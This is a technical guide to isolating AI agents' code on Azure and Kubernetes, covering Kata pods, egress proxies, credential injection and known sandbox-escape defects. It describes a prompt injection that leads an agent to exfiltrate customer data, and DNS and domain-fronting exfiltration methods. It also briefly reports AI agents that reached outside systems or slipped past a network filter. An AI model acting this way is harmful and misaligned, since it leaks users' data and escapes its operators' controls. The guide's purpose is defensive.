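Each AKS node that runs Kata pods is a virtual machine on a physical Azure server. Each pod's virtual machine runs inside the node's, an arrangement called nested virtualization. Petri's *Microsoft Adds Pod Sandboxing to Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* quotes Microsoft's description of a Kata machine that "carves out resources from a parent VM node".

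This arrangement uses two hypervisors. Azure's outer hypervisor runs on the physical server and separates the node from other customers' machines. Microsoft's hypervisor also runs inside the node, where it separates the pods from each other, while Azure's version of Linux manages the pods.

The processor's virtualization features support only one hypervisor directly, so the inner hypervisor relies on the outer one. When a pod's virtual machine causes a VM exit, the processor switches to the outer hypervisor. If the exit concerns the pod, the outer hypervisor passes it to the inner one, which handles it and then resumes the pod through the outer hypervisor.

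The outer hypervisor also has to help with memory. Suppose the inner hypervisor maps page 256 of the pod's memory to page 9,000 of the node's memory, and the outer hypervisor maps page 9,000 to page 70,000 of the server's memory. The processor can use only one table of such mappings in addition to the guest's own page tables. The outer hypervisor therefore builds a combined table that maps page 256 directly to page 70,000, and has to update it when either mapping changes.

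A program that only calculates causes few exits and runs at close to normal speed. Programs that use the disk or network heavily cause more exits, and each exit now takes longer.

Not every rented machine supports nesting. As of July 2026, Kata on AKS required nodes running Azure Linux on a "generation 2" machine size that supports nested virtualization, such as the Dsv5 series. Existing clusters also needed Kubernetes 1.27 or later. According to Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, Azure's cheap B-series and most sizes with Arm processors don't work, and the wrong machine size is the usual reason a Kata pod stays "Pending". Microsoft has added support for the DadsV7 series, which AKS had previously rejected, according to its *Release Notes* (2026) for June.

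Kata can also run directly on a physical server, without nested virtualization. When Google's Agent Sandbox was new, The Stack reported that customers who wanted Kata on Amazon's Kubernetes service had to rent such servers. The Stack considered Azure's version simpler.

The outer hypervisor doesn't protect a company's pods from one another. An attacker who escapes from a pod's virtual machine reaches the company's node. Azure's hypervisor still protects other Azure customers, but the company's other pods on that node, and their data, are exposed.

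An ordinary pod can also attack Kata pods from outside. If it exploits the node's kernel, as the April defect allowed, the attacker controls the host side of every Kata virtual machine on that node. Microsoft advertises that customers can mix Kata and ordinary pods in one cluster, which is reasonable if they run on different nodes. The warm pool guide says AKS marks Kata nodes to keep ordinary pods off them by default, but an operator can override this.

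In Kata, as in other hypervisor sandboxes, whoever controls the host can access the guest's memory. NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser noted this in a panel discussion that the open infrastructure magazine Superuser covered in April 2026. Confidential containers build on Kata to protect the guest from the host too. They encrypt the guest's memory and let the customer verify the machine before trusting it with data.

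### How many pods fit in 64 GiB

On AKS, a pod's memory limit sets the size of its virtual machine, and that size doesn't change while the pod runs. The guest kernel and the Kata agent use some of this memory, so a program in a 2 GiB pod gets somewhat less than 2 GiB. Microsoft suggests running the `free` command in the pod to see how much the kernel and agent use.

The Kata shim, Cloud Hypervisor and virtiofsd run outside the virtual machine and need memory on the node. The runtime class reserves this as "overhead". Microsoft's reference table lists 256 MiB of overhead for a 2 GiB pod, which gives the whole pod a ceiling of

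2,048 + 256 = 2,304 MiB.

The table shows such a pod using 2,063 MiB, of which the virtual machine uses 2,048 and the host programs only 15. The other 241 MiB are a safety margin. If a pod exceeds its ceiling and the node is short of memory, the node's kernel may kill the pod.

When Kubernetes chooses a node, it adds the overhead to the pod's memory request, which is the amount it sets aside for the pod. If the developer gives only a limit, as in the specification above, Kubernetes uses the same value as the request. A node with 64 GiB (65,536 MiB) of allocatable memory, the part available to pods, then has room for the following:

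| Type of pod | Memory reserved for each | Pods on the node |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container, 2 GiB | 2,048 MiB | 32 |
| Kata, 2 GiB with 256 MiB overhead | 2,304 MiB | 28 |
| Kata, 2 GiB with the default 600 MiB overhead | 2,648 MiB | 24 |

Kata takes up the space of four ordinary pods with the overhead from Microsoft's table and eight with the default overhead, although the virtual machines are the same.

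The default overhead is so large because it has to work for pods that have no memory limit. Kubernetes has no figure for the size of such a pod's virtual machine, so the overhead covers the default machine size of 512 MiB plus about 88 MiB for the host programs. Once the developer sets a limit, the pod's request already includes the virtual machine's memory, so most of the 512 MiB is wasted.

A developer can avoid this by creating a runtime class with a smaller overhead. Each class has one fixed overhead, so a cluster with both small and large pods may need several classes. Microsoft lists an overhead of 128 MiB for a 1 GiB pod and 512 MiB for an 8 GiB pod. The built-in class also has a rule that directs pods to Kata nodes. Microsoft's example of a custom class lacks this rule, so the developer has to add it to the class or to each pod.

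With ordinary containers, operators often request less memory than the limit, because most containers rarely reach it. This is riskier with Kata. If every 2 GiB pod requests only 1 GiB and the overhead is 256 MiB, Kubernetes will place 51 pods on the 64 GiB node. Going by Microsoft's table, each pod will use 2,063 MiB whatever its program does, for a total of about 103 GiB.

### Two and a half processors

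A virtual machine can't have half a processor, so Kata rounds up the limit of 2.5 in the specification above and gives the machine three virtual processors. A cgroup then restricts the containers to 2.5 processors' worth of time. If the runtime class reserves one processor for the host programs, Kubernetes sets aside 3.5 processors on the node.

The developer has to set a processor limit, because the Kata shim has no access to processor requests. Suppose an agent runs a test suite in a pod that requests four processors but has no limit. Kubernetes reserves four processors on the node, but the virtual machine gets only one. The tests run slowly, and other pods can't use the rest of the reserved capacity. Microsoft therefore recommends setting the request and the limit to the same value.

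### Settings that weaken the isolation

Some pod settings deliberately connect a container to its host. For example, a `hostPath` volume mounts a directory from the node into the pod. In a Kata pod, the guest can then read the node's files in that directory, and change them unless the volume is read-only. If the directory contains the node's start-up scripts, hostile code could add a command that the node will run later, without attacking the hypervisor.

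Microsoft makes an exception for files under `/dev`, which represent devices. Kata takes these from the guest instead of the node. For everything else, Microsoft recommends avoiding `hostPath` unless necessary, and a built-in Azure policy can block it across a cluster.

Privileged mode is less dangerous in a Kata pod than in an ordinary one, where it gives a container access to the host's devices. In a Kata pod on AKS, a privileged container gets root access to the guest but no host devices. But hostile code with that access can attack the VMM and virtiofsd without first exploiting the guest kernel. Microsoft advises using privileged pods only when necessary and limiting them to trusted users.

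Alibaba Cloud is stricter. Its virtual machine pods can't run in privileged mode, use the host's network or see the host's processes, because these settings would have to cross the virtual machine's boundary.

### What may stop working

Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*, written before the feature's general release, also rules out host networking. A program that monitors all of a node's network traffic therefore can't run in a Kata pod.

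Developers are more likely to miss `kubectl port-forward`, a command that connects their own computer to a port in a pod. It doesn't work with Kata pods because the kubelet tries to reach the port on the node, while the program is listening inside the virtual machine. Developers can still run commands in the pod or connect through a proxy in the cluster.

The preview article lists two more restrictions. AKS didn't support storage drivers that use Kubernetes' standard interface, including the one that mounts secrets from a vault, and Microsoft's security product, Defender for Containers, couldn't assess Kata pods. Microsoft's newer guide to memory and security doesn't mention either restriction, so a team that needs attached disks or Defender should test them on a Kata node before moving its agents there.

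Any virtual machine makes monitoring harder. A security tool on the node can watch the system calls that ordinary containers make to the node's kernel, but not those that a Kata pod makes to its guest kernel. The operator can still see from outside how much memory and processor time the pod uses. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) announced that Container insights, Azure's monitoring service for containers, could cover such pods.

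Installing a monitoring tool in the guest gives more detail, but hostile code with root access could stop it or falsify its reports. Kaiser raised this problem in the April panel. Janet Kuo of Google, who helps maintain Kubernetes, recommended collecting logs entirely outside the sandbox, for instance by recording when each sandbox starts, pauses and stops. Such logs are trustworthy, but they don't show which files an agent read.

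Microsoft has also started to block settings that don't work with Kata. Since April 2026, it has blocked the use of Kata on AKS with Artifact Streaming, which lets a container start before its whole image has arrived. In June it began to block FIPS, a US government standard for encryption software, on Kata nodes. Before that, customers could turn on FIPS without getting an error, even though the Kata node image didn't comply.

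### Which of Microsoft's instructions still apply

Microsoft first offered Pod Sandboxing, its name for Kata on AKS, as a preview. Microsoft (2025) announced general availability at its Ignite conference in November of that year, and Jiang (2026), in *Kata Containers Comes to Azure Kubernetes Services*, confirmed it in February. Copies of the preview article still circulate, and several of its instructions are now wrong:

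| | Preview article | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Status | preview, not meant for production | generally available since November 2025 |
| Runtime class | `kata-mshv-vm-isolation` | `kata-vm-isolation` |
| Setting for the nodes | `KataMshvVmIsolation` | `KataVmIsolation` |
| Memory of a pod without a limit | 2 GB | 512 MiB |
| Memory of a pod with a limit | 2 GB plus the limit | the limit |
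| Processors of a pod with a limit | one plus the limit | the limit, rounded up |

The new names help to date the instructions. Microsoft's *Release 2025-08-29* (2025) introduced the new runtime class alongside the old one, and Microsoft's *Release 2025-09-21* (2025) announced that both new names would replace the old ones. The guide that gives 512 MiB uses the new runtime class, so it is the more recent source. The warm pool guide for AKS wrongly describes the old class name as the one in newer documentation, and it still tells readers to register for the preview.

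The change in memory sizing can break a pod that used to work. With a 2 GiB limit, the preview created a virtual machine of about 4 GB, which left plenty of room for the guest kernel. The same limit now produces a 2 GiB machine, so a program that needs nearly 2 GiB for itself may run out of memory. The developer should raise the limit to make room for the guest kernel and the Kata agent.

### Agent Sandbox: managing pods for agents

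Kata isolates a pod, but it doesn't give each user a workspace, keep the user's files or suspend the workspace. Kubernetes' usual tools don't handle these tasks well either, because they mostly manage groups of similar pods. A web service might have ten identical pods, and if one fails, Kubernetes replaces it. An agent's workspace, by contrast, belongs to one user, contains files that no other pod has, and is idle most of the time.

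An operator could build such a workspace from existing parts by giving each user a group of one pod, a network address and a disk. Kubernetes (2026) warns that managing this for many agents becomes "an operational nightmare". At the KubeCon conference in November 2025, Google introduced Agent Sandbox, an open-source project to solve this problem (Kaiser, 2025, *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*). The software has since passed version 1.0, but its main interface is still labelled beta.

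Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes four new kinds of object that the project adds to a cluster:

- A **Sandbox** is a single pod with a permanent network name and, if the operator wants, permanent storage. Agent Sandbox can pause it, resume it or delete it at a set time.
- A **SandboxTemplate** contains the settings for a type of sandbox, such as its container image, runtime class and network rules.
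- A **SandboxWarmPool** keeps a chosen number of sandboxes from a template running before anyone needs them.
- A **SandboxClaim** is a request for one sandbox, which Agent Sandbox can fill from the warm pool.

In the warm pool guide for AKS, an administrator creates a template that selects the Kata runtime class, and a warm pool that uses the template. When a user opens the application, it submits a claim. Agent Sandbox assigns the user one of the waiting pods, writes the pod's name into the claim and starts a replacement.

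Alice's messages then go to a router, a small proxy that serves all users and forwards each message to the sandbox specified in it. The template includes a network rule that lets only the router connect to the sandboxes, but some clusters lack the software to enforce such rules and ignore them without warning.

In the guide's setup, every agent starts its replies with its owner's name so that misrouted messages are easy to spot. If Alice receives a reply that begins "I am bob's agent", her message went to the wrong pod.

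This test doesn't stop Alice from naming Bob's sandbox on purpose. As with session identifiers on Azure, the application has to check who owns a sandbox before it forwards a message, and the router should stay private. The guide's router doesn't require a login, which the guide says is acceptable only for a demonstration.

### Waiting, sleeping and waking

Starting a new pod adds about a second, according to Kubernetes, and a Kata pod takes longer because it must boot a virtual machine. Kubernetes says that warm pools "effectively" eliminate this delay. The AKS guide, however, says a claim is ready in "a couple of seconds" even with a warm pool, so developers shouldn't assume that it is instant. Neither source gives measurements.

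Waiting pods also use memory that the company pays for. Ten Kata pods of 2 GiB, each with 256 MiB of overhead, reserve 22.5 GiB, so a large warm pool can fill a node before any user logs in.

Agent Sandbox can save money by scaling an idle sandbox down to zero pods. When a pod stops, its programs stop too, so Kubernetes' statement that sandboxes can later "resume exactly where they left off" is true only of what is on permanent storage. In the AKS example, the agent keeps each conversation in memory, and the guide warns that a restart erases it. The project's overview lists "deep hibernation", which would save a sandbox's state to storage, among its goals. If an agent's database or web server must continue from the same instruction, the agent needs a memory snapshot, such as those Azure Sandboxes offer.

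### Kata or gVisor underneath

Agent Sandbox relies on the runtime class in the pod's settings to isolate code. For untrusted code, this is usually gVisor or Kata. Installing Agent Sandbox without choosing one doesn't make generated code any safer.

The choice between Kata and gVisor often depends on the cluster. AKS installs Kata on the nodes when a customer asks for it, but on Google's Kubernetes service the operator has to install it. gVisor is the alternative on nodes that don't support nested virtualization, though it isn't fully compatible with Linux.

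Administrators can use templates to enforce a runtime class. If users can only submit claims, every sandbox they receive has the runtime class from the administrator's template. Users who can also create pods or Sandbox objects directly can omit the runtime class, so the administrator should either withhold this permission or have the cluster reject pods that don't use the required class.

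## What isolated code can still reach

The runtime class determines how hard it is for code to break out of a pod, but an attacker may not need to break out to steal data. Suppose a shop employee puts a file of 40,000 customers into a sandbox and asks an agent to work out which ones are about to leave. The sandbox has an open internet connection so that the agent can install packages and look things up. The agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and adds a line to its program that sends the customer file to the attacker's website.

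Even if the virtual machine has no defects, the stranger gets the file. The guest kernel opens the file because the program has permission to read it, and the host forwards the packets because the sandbox has permission to use the internet. The employee still gets a correct analysis, and no code leaves the virtual machine.

Podala Narasimha, drawing on the programmer Simon Willison and a rule from Meta, says this kind of harm arises when an agent reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and can send data out or change something. Removing any one of these three conditions sharply limits the damage. The shop could use one sandbox to read the web without access to the customer file, and another to analyse the file without network access. The hidden instruction might still reach the second sandbox in notes from the first, but the program there couldn't send the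 file anywhere.

Careless settings can let isolated code reach outside its sandbox, even without an attacker. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Closing the network

The simplest way to control egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox, is to allow none. Azure's dynamic sessions block egress by default, and the travel agent's charts don't need it. The shop's analysis could probably run without it too, since Microsoft also preinstalls scikit-learn, a library for statistical prediction. Microsoft warns that if a developer turns egress on, untrusted code can also use the connection to attack others, for example by flooding a website with requests.

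Other companies, such as the web host Vercel, allow all network traffic by default in the sandboxes they sell, which makes it easy to install packages. Vercel's strictest setting blocks all traffic, including DNS lookups, which turn names such as github.com into numerical addresses.

Blocking DNS matters because a lookup can carry data. A lookup of `maria-lopez-4417.thief.example` eventually reaches the DNS server that the thief runs for that domain, where the thief can read the customer's name. A filter that checks only web connections misses such lookups. Ghosh cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

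### Addresses and domain names

Many tasks need some network access, so the developer has to list the permitted destinations. Kubernetes' standard network policies identify destinations by IP address. This works well for an internal database whose address rarely changes, but badly for outside services. If a provider moves its service to a new address, the policy will block it. Large hosting networks also serve thousands of websites from the same addresses, so a rule that permits one site can also permit others at the same address.

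Podala Narasimha considers IP address rules insufficient for controlling access to outside services and recommends rules based on domain names, which Kubernetes clusters can enforce with network software such as Cilium. In one example policy, an agent can reach only DNS, a gateway that checks its tool calls, and one model service. Sandboxes for generated code usually have no outside access.

A program can get around domain rules through domain fronting. When it opens an HTTPS connection, it normally names the website in its first message, before encryption starts, and a filter can read that name. But the program can give a permitted name in that message, then request a different site on the same servers once the connection is encrypted. Vercel warns that its domain list controls only the name a connection negotiates, not which site the request reaches.

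### A proxy outside the sandbox

A proxy can check the request itself. Azure Sandboxes have one outside the virtual machine, where generated code can't switch it off. Microsoft's *Control egress* recommends denying all requests by default and allowing only the hosts that the work needs. Rules can also match a request's path and method, so a developer can allow reading (GET) but not sending (POST). The first matching rule applies, so narrow rules have to come before broad ones.

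A proxy has to decrypt an HTTPS request to see its path. It presents its own certificate in place of the website's, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust the authority that issued it. Cloudflare creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox, so hostile code can't use the key to impersonate websites (Cloudflare, 2026). Programs that accept only one certificate for a website stop working behind such a proxy.

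Microsoft offers three levels of inspection, and only one of them would have protected the customer file:

- **Full** enforces all the rules. It also blocks traffic other than web requests, except lookups through Azure's DNS.
- **Partial** can change requests to selected hosts, for instance by adding a key, but lets other HTTPS traffic through without inspection. Deny rules don't work.
- **None** bypasses the proxy.

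Microsoft doesn't describe a way to restrict DNS lookups in full mode, so a company with very sensitive files should test whether a sandbox can look up any name. A new policy takes a few seconds to apply, so developers should set it when they create the sandbox. Otherwise, hostile code could run before the policy takes effect.

A company can also use a webhook rule to decide on outbound requests itself. Azure's proxy calls the company's service for each matching request and applies the decision it returns. The example in Microsoft's *Make dynamic egress decisions with a webhook* uses such a rule for calls to a model and denies the request if the webhook fails.

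The proxy also helps when other checks fail. InfoQ (2026) describes an optional Microsoft toolkit that scans a program's structure and checks which tools it uses before running it. If the scan misses a connection to a forbidden host, the proxy still blocks it, because the egress list works independently of the scan.

### Stolen data on a permitted site

Microsoft's example policy permits `*.github.com`, which is sensible for an agent that works on code. But anyone can open a GitHub account and store files there. If the shop's program contained a key to the thief's account, it could upload the customer file to that account, and the proxy would allow the request because the host is permitted.

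A longer list of permitted sites gives a thief more ways to send data out. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, can restrict an organisation's sandboxes to a standard list that includes GitHub, the package registries PyPI and npm, and the model services of OpenAI and Anthropic. This list would have stopped the upload to the stranger's website, but several of the services on it accept data from anyone with an account. Ghosh gives a less obvious example, a public service for the Go programming language that fetches code from whatever site the requested name points to. If that service is permitted, a program can put data in the name and the service will pass it on.

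Narrower rules help if the agent only has to read. The developer can permit GET requests to one repository's path and nothing else. But a model service has to accept free text, and rules about hosts, paths and methods that let a question through would also let a customer list through. The proxy can reduce this risk by replacing any key the program sends with the company's own, so that the data goes to the company's account instead of the thief's. Keeping the customer file away from any program that needs these sites is safer still.

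### Keys that code can read

Programs often receive keys as environment variables, which are named values that a process gets when it starts. One line of Python can print all of these variables. Anyone who copies a permanent key can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it.

Microsoft's overview describes Azure Sandboxes putting secrets into environment variables, but according to Microsoft's *Secrets* page, Azure does not do this automatically, and developers refer to secrets in proxy rules instead. The *Secrets* page is more specific and probably right, but it is worth printing the variables in a test sandbox before storing a real key.

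A program that uses a managed identity doesn't need a permanent key. The developer gives the identity permissions, and the program asks Azure for a temporary token. On an ordinary Azure virtual machine, it sends a web request to a special internal address. Microsoft notes that this works for any program on the machine that can make web requests, which would include generated code. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires, and code still running in the sandbox can request another.

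For this reason, Microsoft doesn't let code in dynamic sessions use a managed identity by default. Developers can enable this for custom containers, but any program in the session can then create tokens. Azure Sandboxes attach the identity to a whole group, as Microsoft's *Identity* explains, so a permission that one sandbox needs goes to every sandbox in the group. Permissions should therefore be narrow, such as read access to one set of reports rather than the whole storage account.

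Kubernetes normally puts a token for the cluster's API into every pod, including Kata pods. The virtual machine doesn't protect this token from the code, because both are inside it. Podala Narasimha recommends turning this off for sandboxes with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. On AKS, the node under a Kata pod is also an Azure virtual machine with an internal address that issues tokens. Operators should block that address for sandbox pods and confirm from inside a pod that the block works.

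### Keys that stay with the proxy

The proxy can also add the key to a request, which is called credential injection. Suppose an agent needs to read issues on GitHub. The developer stores a GitHub token outside the sandbox, and the program sends its request with a placeholder or no key. The proxy checks the destination, puts the real token in the request and forwards it. Code in the sandbox can't find the token, even if it prints every variable and searches every file.

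In Azure Sandboxes, this is a proxy rule that changes a request's headers, the lines that come before its contents. *Egress policies and network controls for Azure Container Apps sandboxes (early access)*, a Microsoft draft that survives in an unofficial copy, lists three sources for the value the rule adds: fixed text, a stored secret, or a fresh token from a managed identity. E2B has a similar feature in private beta. Its proxy gets a new token for each request, and each token is meant for one outside service.

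Some cloud services check a signature that the program calculates for each request using the secret key, so they never receive the key itself. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes a Kubernetes gateway for this case. The sandbox signs the request with a fake key, and the gateway signs it again with the real one.

Hostile code can still use a key that it cannot read, because the proxy adds the GitHub token to every matching request, including one that deletes a repository. As with a host function in Hyperlight, the code can act through permissions that it doesn't have itself. The token should therefore allow only what the task needs, and the proxy rule should limit which paths and methods the code can request.

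The website may also send the key back. Microsoft's sample rule adds a test header to requests for a page on httpbin.org, a site for testing web requests, and that page replies with the headers it received. This is harmless with a test value, but a real key would end up inside the sandbox.

### Files in and results out

The shop could have made the theft less serious by keeping unnecessary data out of the sandbox. To predict which customers will leave, a program needs the dates and amounts of their orders, but not their names, addresses or phone numbers. The application can replace each name with a random number and keep the list that links numbers to names outside the sandbox.

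Making the input read-only stops a faulty program from damaging the only copy, but it doesn't stop a hostile one from reading the data and sending it out. In a dynamic session, the application uploads a copy, so the original is safe from damage anyway. In a Kata pod, operators should mount shared volumes read-only where they can and avoid mounting directories from the host.

Results can contain spreadsheet formulas or web page scripts, so they need checking before other people or programs open them. Results can even carry data out of a sandbox that has no network. For example, a hostile program could write its report as a web page that loads an image from an attacker's website, with customer details in the image's address. When someone opens the report, their browser requests the image and sends the details to the attacker. An application can prevent this by accepting only plain text and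 simple images, or by blocking outside content when it displays a report.

Code needs the most careful review. A patch that fixes a test might also change the script that the company's build server runs after the next update, and that server often holds the keys for publishing software.

### Network defaults on Azure

| | Dynamic sessions | Azure Sandboxes | Kata pods on AKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound access at first | off | through Microsoft's proxy | on |
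| Available rules | on or off for the whole pool | host, path and method, for each sandbox | address, or domain name with suitable network software |
| Credential injection | none listed | part of the proxy | needs a separate gateway |
| Identity tokens for code | off at first, custom containers only | one identity setting for the whole group | Kubernetes token present at first |
| Date of the documentation | May 2026 | undated, the overview describes the general release | October 2026 |

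The column for Kata pods describes Kubernetes' usual behaviour, because Kata strengthens a pod's isolation but doesn't add network rules. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the Azure Sandboxes proxy allows or denies traffic when a developer sets no policy, so developers should always set one.

Dynamic sessions are the safest of the three with default settings. They are also the least flexible. If a program needs data from one website, the developer has to either give it access to the whole internet or have the application fetch the data for it. Azure Sandboxes are a better choice for programs that need a few outside services.

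A group of Azure Sandboxes can also join a company's private network. Microsoft's *VNet* explains that the sandboxes can then reach private services, connected networks and machines in the company's buildings. The shop's agent could query the customer database without anyone uploading a file, but hostile code could also try to access every other system within reach. Since all sandboxes in a group share its network, those that don't need private access belong in a separate group.

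### How Tracekit Box decides what leaves

Tracekit Box combines most of these controls. It runs each job in a microVM without a network card. A separate program on the host, called the signer, checks each action against a set of rules and signs a record of the result. The agent can't reach the signer or its signing key.

If the shop's agent ran in Tracekit Box, its attempt to contact the stranger's website would go as follows:

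1. The program asks the proxy on the host for a connection.
2. The website isn't on the operator's list. The proxy asks the signer, which may refuse.
3. If the signer agrees, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.
4. The proxy looks up the website's address only after approval, because the lookup itself could carry data.
5. The proxy refuses private addresses and the cloud's internal token address. Otherwise it connects to the exact address it has just checked, so a hostile DNS server can't substitute another one.
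6. The proxy checks that the name at the start of the HTTPS connection matches the name the program asked for.

Connections to a permitted website don't need the person's approval, but they still go through the signer. Each sandbox can have at most 16 connections waiting for approval, so a hostile program can't overwhelm the person with requests. The person approves a destination without seeing the data being sent, and might well approve one with a harmless-looking name.

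Ghosh ties each key to exact hosts and one header. The proxy blocks a request if it finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic that it reads. The proxy also removes the real key from replies, even in common encodings. By default, it reads only unencrypted traffic and connections to hosts that have a key. On other encrypted connections, it can read the site's name but not the contents, so it would not block a customer file sent to a permitted site.

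Before changing the user's project, Tracekit Box checks that it and Git, the standard tool for tracking code, read the job's patch the same way, so no file can skip the review. Changes to build scripts and other sensitive files need the user's explicit consent. The signer must then allow every file before Tracekit Box writes any of them. If a write fails halfway, Tracekit Box lists the files it has changed but doesn't restore them.

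The records form a chain, so altering one later breaks it, and a user can check this offline. A valid chain proves that nobody has changed the records, but not that the job was harmless. In the runs Ghosh published, the signer ran under the same user account as the main program, so another program under that account could have signed false records. Commands that a script starts inside the microVM are not recorded unless they try to send data out.

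### What Ghosh's evaluation tested

Each of the 13 end-to-end checks tried one example of a rule. A request to an unlisted website waited for approval and failed when nobody gave it. A request to the cloud's internal token address also failed, while a package installation from PyPI succeeded. A test key reached its own server in the correct header, and the proxy blocked the placeholder in a different header. Other tests fed the proxy many more forms of addresses and keys, but did not run the complete system.

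Ghosh also published the record of a demonstration in which a person typed the commands. It contains 102 signed entries, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. Tracekit Box refused two connection attempts, one to an unlisted website and one to the internal token address.

The signer's standard rules flagged all 39 connections as suspicious and allowed every one. Most of them came from ordinary work such as installing packages, so the warnings would not help a reviewer look for a stolen file in this record. Ghosh did not measure how much the proxy and the signer slow down each connection.

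## Known failures of the isolation boundary

Proxies, network rules and hidden keys protect data only while code stays inside its sandbox. Code that escapes through a defect in the boundary may be able to disable or bypass these controls. Researchers have found such defects in ordinary containers, gVisor and virtual machines.

### The shared kernel and the container runtime

The Linux defect of April 2026, which let an unprivileged program in an ordinary AKS pod become root on the node, is a typical failure of a shared kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, lists another example, CVE-2025-21756 (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded defects). The kernel's code for vsock, the channel between guests and their host, could keep using an object it had already freed, which might give a local program higher privileges. Patching the kernel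 fixes this defect. The paper concludes that such a defect endangers containers directly, microVMs only through their guest kernels, and gVisor hardly at all, because the Sentry doesn't pass vsock requests to the host.

The container runtime can fail too. Docker and many Kubernetes clusters use a runtime called runc to set up each container. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three defects in runc: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. While runc prepares a container, it mounts files and writes settings with high privileges. A malicious container could redirect some of this work to `/proc`, the directory through which Linux exposes kernel settings, and then crash the host or break out completely.

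The attacker has to control how a new container mounts its files, for example through an untrusted image. A Python program in a container that the operator set up safely doesn't have that control. But coding agents often write Dockerfiles, the instructions for building images, and these can also specify mounts. An agent that builds images with the host's Docker could therefore gain that control.

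Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fix all three defects. Ubuntu's first update caused new faults, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected on 24 November. Running the container's programs as a non-root user also blocks the first two defects, as does using a user namespace in which root inside the container is not root on the host. For the third, Sarai suggests rootless containers, where runc itself has fewer rights. AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux systems for restricting programs, can't stop the full version of that attack.

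### Virtual devices

CVE-2026-5747, a defect in Firecracker's optional PCI support, let a guest change the settings of a virtual device's request queues after the device had started. This could make the VMM write outside the memory it should use. According to NVD, running code on the host requires something beyond root in the guest, such as a custom guest kernel or a particular snapshot configuration. The defect affects versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it.

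Cloud Hypervisor, the VMM that AKS uses for Kata pods, had a defect that could be exploited under fewer conditions. CVE-2026-45782, published in May 2026, was in the virtual disk code and affected the default configuration. The VMM could free memory while a disk request was still using it. According to the project's advisory, quoted by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, an attacker could turn this into "a full guest-to-host (VM) escape". A researcher from Qubes OS, a desktop system that isolates programs in virtual machines, reported the defect, and the project released a fix with the advisory. Anyone who runs Kata on Cloud Hypervisor should check that their nodes have the fixed version.

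Both VMMs use Rust, but a VMM has to work directly with memory that the guest can change, and the Rust compiler can't check all of that code.

### Files that cross the boundary

An early version of virtiofsd, the file-sharing program that Kata uses, was part of QEMU and had a defect, CVE-2020-35517. A guest with root privileges could create a special file for a host device in the shared directory, then use it to read from or write to that device. QEMU's developers fixed this by making virtiofsd refuse to open special files. A newer virtiofsd written in Rust has since replaced that version, but Rust doesn't prevent logic errors like this one.

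Disk images can also expose host files. In February 2026, Cloud Hypervisor published CVE-2026-27211, which concerned the QCOW image format. A QCOW image can name another file as its base, and a guest could abuse this feature to read files on the host. The project again released the fix on the same day.

### The hypervisor itself

Defects in the hypervisor are especially serious because no jailer or system-call filter around the VMM contains them. One such defect, CVE-2021-29657, was in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors. If an operator let a guest run its own virtual machines, a hostile guest could bypass KVM's protection of certain host processor registers. Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero showed that this could lead to a full escape even if the VMM had no defects. Linux 5.11.12 fixed it.

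Most sandboxes for agents don't need nested virtualization, so operators can turn it off in the guest, but some products leave it on. In Arrakis, an open-source sandbox that uses Cloud Hypervisor, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that an ordinary program in the guest could open the device that controls KVM. The device returned real values for three harmless queries. They did not try to create a virtual machine, but a hostile program probably could, which would let it reach much more hypervisor code.

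Microsoft's Hyper-V has had serious defects too. One of them, CVE-2021-28476, was in its virtual network switch, which runs in the kernel of the privileged operating system that manages the other virtual machines. A guest could exploit the flaw to crash the host and perhaps run code on it. Microsoft patched it in May 2021.

### Secrets that leak through the processor

A processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, it throws the results away, but traces remain in its caches. Suppose the processor briefly uses a secret number, 77, to pick an entry from a table of 256. It then cancels the operation, but entry 77 stays in the cache. An attacker who times a read of every entry will find that entry 77 loads fastest, and so learns the secret without having permission to read it.

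The two relevant families of attack are microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) and Spectre. MDS picks up data from small buffers inside a processor core. Spectre manipulates the processor's predictions so that the victim's own program leaves traces of its secret data.

In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested how much Firecracker helps against microarchitectural attacks. They ran existing proof-of-concept attacks on an Intel Skylake server, first directly on the host, then within one microVM and between two. They tested Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 with various protections switched on and off.

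With the kernel's protections off, one version of an MDS attack called Medusa leaked data between two microVMs but not between two ordinary processes, so the virtual machines had made a new leak possible. Turning off hyperthreading, as Amazon's guide recommended, stopped only one of the five Medusa combinations that worked between microVMs. Also enabling the kernel setting that clears the processor's buffers stopped all five. Most Linux systems enable that setting by default, but Amazon's guide didn't mention it.

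Turning off hyperthreading worked better against most of the other MDS attacks. But one type of Spectre still leaked data between microVMs that took turns on the same core, even with all the recommended protections on. Another type leaked data only when the microVMs ran on a shared core at the same time. Weissman and colleagues suspect that a Linux defect caused the second leak by silently disabling one of the protections.

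These experiments show that data can leak, but not how easily someone could steal a real customer's password. For the Spectre tests between microVMs, the researchers turned off the random placement of programs in memory and chose which core each microVM used. The victim programs were demonstrations. Amazon replied that its own services had further protections. It agreed that Firecracker depends on the processor's firmware and on secure host and guest systems to prevent such leaks, and planned to update the guide.

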